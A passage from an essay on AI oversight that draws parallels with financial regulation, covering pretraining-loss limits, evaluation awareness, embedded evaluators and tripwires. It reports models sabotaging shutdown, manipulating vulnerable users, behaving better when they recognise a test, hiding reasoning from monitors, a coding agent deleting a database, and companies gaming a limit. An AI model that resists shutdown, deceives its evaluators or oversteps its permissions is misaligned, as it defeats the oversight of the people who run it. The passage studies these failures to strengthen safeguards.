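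The measure is useful because it gives a continuous number for a model's general strength, even for abilities that nobody has thought to test. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that it is an excellent research tool and can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures in response.

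Those advantages are clearest when the pace of progress changes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If log-perplexity were 0.05 above a limit, it would take more than two years to reach the limit at the earlier pace but only about four months at the newer one, which leaves little time to develop better monitoring.

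However, the trend is less certain because the figures are based on a small amount of text. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the sudden acceleration may come from OpenAI's method of measurement. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. So a limit at 0.70 would be a guess about where danger begins, even if developers could measure the score precisely.

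Tracking perplexity would also have missed much of AI's recent progress. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from models that reason before they answer.

Kaplan's first objection concerns this blind spot. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

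Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a wide uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The estimate also comes from a period without a limit, and a limit would give companies more reason to improve the rest of their training.

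Kaplan also thinks gaming the measure would cost almost nothing, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Lehman had to pay extra for the deals that lowered its reported leverage, so by Kaplan's account the loss would be even easier to distort. Davidmanheim partly disagrees. He thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he accepts that a developer could deliberately worsen its model's score on a particular set of text.

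Scores from different companies need adjusting before they can be compared, even if everyone is honest. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of −ln p over the passage is 700 for both. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their per-token scores are 0.70 and 0.50. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing scores directly would make Anthropic's models seem closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

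Kaplan's most important objection is that a limit would change how companies train their models. If a limit covers only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model depart from its developer's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Banks responded similarly to capital rules by moving mortgages into forms that the rules treated as safer.

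The Lucas critique applies here too, because the link between loss and capability comes from years when no company had to keep its loss above a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes how companies could also get around such a limit by spending the waiting time finding better training methods. Capabilities could then jump when the limit was lifted.

Kaplan argues convincingly against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki did not propose that. Kaplan would keep perplexity and also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The harder disagreement will be over where to set the first limit, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI's proposal does not specify these details, and each company has a commercial interest in them.

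### Testing a model that may recognise the test

Economists cannot rerun history, so they can never know whether Thailand would have avoided its crisis with larger reserves. AI researchers can change one detail and run the same model again. In one experiment, they trained an AI agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right. It had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to get the coin, which researchers could not have seen from its perfect record in training.

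Researchers can also measure how often a behaviour occurs. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down during a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. With 100 runs, chance would normally move the result by no more than about 8 percentage points either way. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it for some models. Experiments like this can therefore test remedies as well as measure dangers, and they avoid a problem in research on financial crises, which has to compare governments that acted with governments that did not.

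The precision applies only to one model in one situation. A new model may behave differently, so researchers have to repeat the work every few months. A large test can also miss rare dangers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users while treating everyone else properly, even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36 percent chance of including no vulnerable users. Testers would do better to include them deliberately, but they would need to know in advance which kind of vulnerability matters.

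A model may also react to being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that the written reasoning of several advanced models often contained statements that they might be in a test. The models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of this than when they were not. In a November 2026 post, Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising both tests and training, and today's methods of checking their behaviour to become less reliable.

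A model's safety record can improve simply because the model gets better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it treats as real and in 1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a rate of 5.5 percent. If a later version recognises 90 percent of them but otherwise behaves the same, they will measure 1.9 percent, although the rate in real use is still 10 percent.

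Financial indicators can also look best when danger is growing, as stress indexes did in early 2007. In that case the reaction came from people who profited from the calm, whereas an AI model may itself react to being tested. This is more like a bank tidying its accounts for the reporting date, except that the model might detect the test from small clues that the examiner did not know were there.

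Researchers can reduce the problem by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the results. They can also sample ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, although privacy may limit how much they can read. Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. One study cited by Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors found that models do not always reveal their real reasoning there. Another found that when a task is so difficult that models need to write out their reasoning, they struggle to hide it from a monitor unless they get detailed help. The method is therefore more useful for detecting complicated plans than simple misbehaviour.

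### Examiners inside the companies

Outside evaluators could look for such problems before a company releases a model. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Sizov reports that there are six evaluators and that they have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

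METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, so if it objects, outsiders at least know where to ask questions. METR is therefore in a stronger position than the IMF staff who negotiated the wording of their reports with governments.

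A warning about a model also has to arrive before release if it is to influence the decision to release it. A short delay may be sensible if the report describes a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges says this would probably be a conflict of interest under the rules for financial auditors.

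He wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the ban on vetoes answers part of his criticism. The ban does not give METR a bank regulator's power to order changes. The social ties are also a real concern, given how reluctant IMF staff were to contradict American and British officials whose expertise they admired.

It would be hard to avoid ties between evaluators and AI companies entirely, because people who understand the most advanced models often work with the companies that build them. For example, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo has announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI. Evaluators without such ties might be less inclined to defer to a company, but they might also be less likely to notice problems. Using several groups with different funding and methods would help, and Anthropic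 also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If another group can repeat a test and get the same result, outsiders do not have to rely entirely on the evaluators' independence. Examiners also need to know which questions to ask. Lehman's regulators, for example, did not know about its quarter-end deals.

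### Acting on uncertain warnings

Fixing a response in advance can prevent an argument over what to do once a warning arrives. Nobody at the IMF had the job of following up on Rajan's speech. An AI company that finds a dangerous behaviour just before a release has strong reasons to explain it away. It could commit beforehand that if a model reaches an outside server without permission, it will stop every run of that model until an outside evaluator has checked how it got out. This rule depends on a recorded event, so it leaves less room for argument about the model's motives.

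A fixed response can do harm if the trigger is badly chosen. Companies have no past catastrophes to guide that choice, so they might stop useful work over a harmless behaviour, or continue despite a dangerous one because no trigger covered it. A company that expects a limit might also rush to finish a training run before it takes effect, much as investors might hurry to beat one of Grabel's restrictions.

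Deciding when the response should end can be even harder. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume development after a limit. He would prefer limits on computing power or a required delay before a model is used. Small responses avoid some of this difficulty, since a week of extra testing is easy to justify after a weak signal. A long halt to development needs stronger evidence, or at least a clear account of what would end it.

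Several indicators are harder to evade than one, unless they all fail for the same reason. Suppose four measures each catch 60 percent of dangerous models and give a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. If they fail independently, different rules for combining them give these results.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One particular measure | 60% | 10% |
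| Any of the four | 97% | 34% |
| At least two of the four | 82% | 5% |

Requiring two signals is better than relying on one measure in both respects. But if all four measures are tests that a model can recognise, they may all miss the same dangerous model, and the advantage disappears. It makes more sense to combine different kinds of evidence, such as predictions on secret text, results on difficult tasks, and records of what agents did in ordinary use. Computing power could be another, since large data centres are hard to hide, but it is an imperfect guide because better methods let companies build more capable models with the same amount.

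More indicators also make it easier for companies and governments to dismiss an alarm, since at least one measure will usually look reassuring. Someone has to decide beforehand how to combine the indicators, and that rule needs testing on AI models whose behaviour researchers already know. The long list of unranked risks in the IMF's reports before 2008 did little to help the officials who read them.

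Some safeguards work without any warning. Denying the coding assistant permission to change the database would have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup would have limited the damage. Neither safeguard requires anyone to decide whether the model was deceptive. Сизов links to a TechCrunch report from October 2026 that Anthropic was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet, which would contain a badly behaved agent even if its developers had not foreseen the danger. Such safeguards are the equivalent of the permanent capital that Cecchetti and Schoenholtz want banks to hold.

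Such protections make AI less useful even when nothing is wrong. An agent without internet access cannot book a flight, and one that needs approval for every change to a database saves its user little work. Competition gives companies a reason to loosen the restrictions, and companies outside an agreement may never adopt them. A safeguard can also fail, as OpenAI's training sandbox did. Developers still have to measure how capable their models are, because a sandbox that holds this year's agent may not hold the next one.
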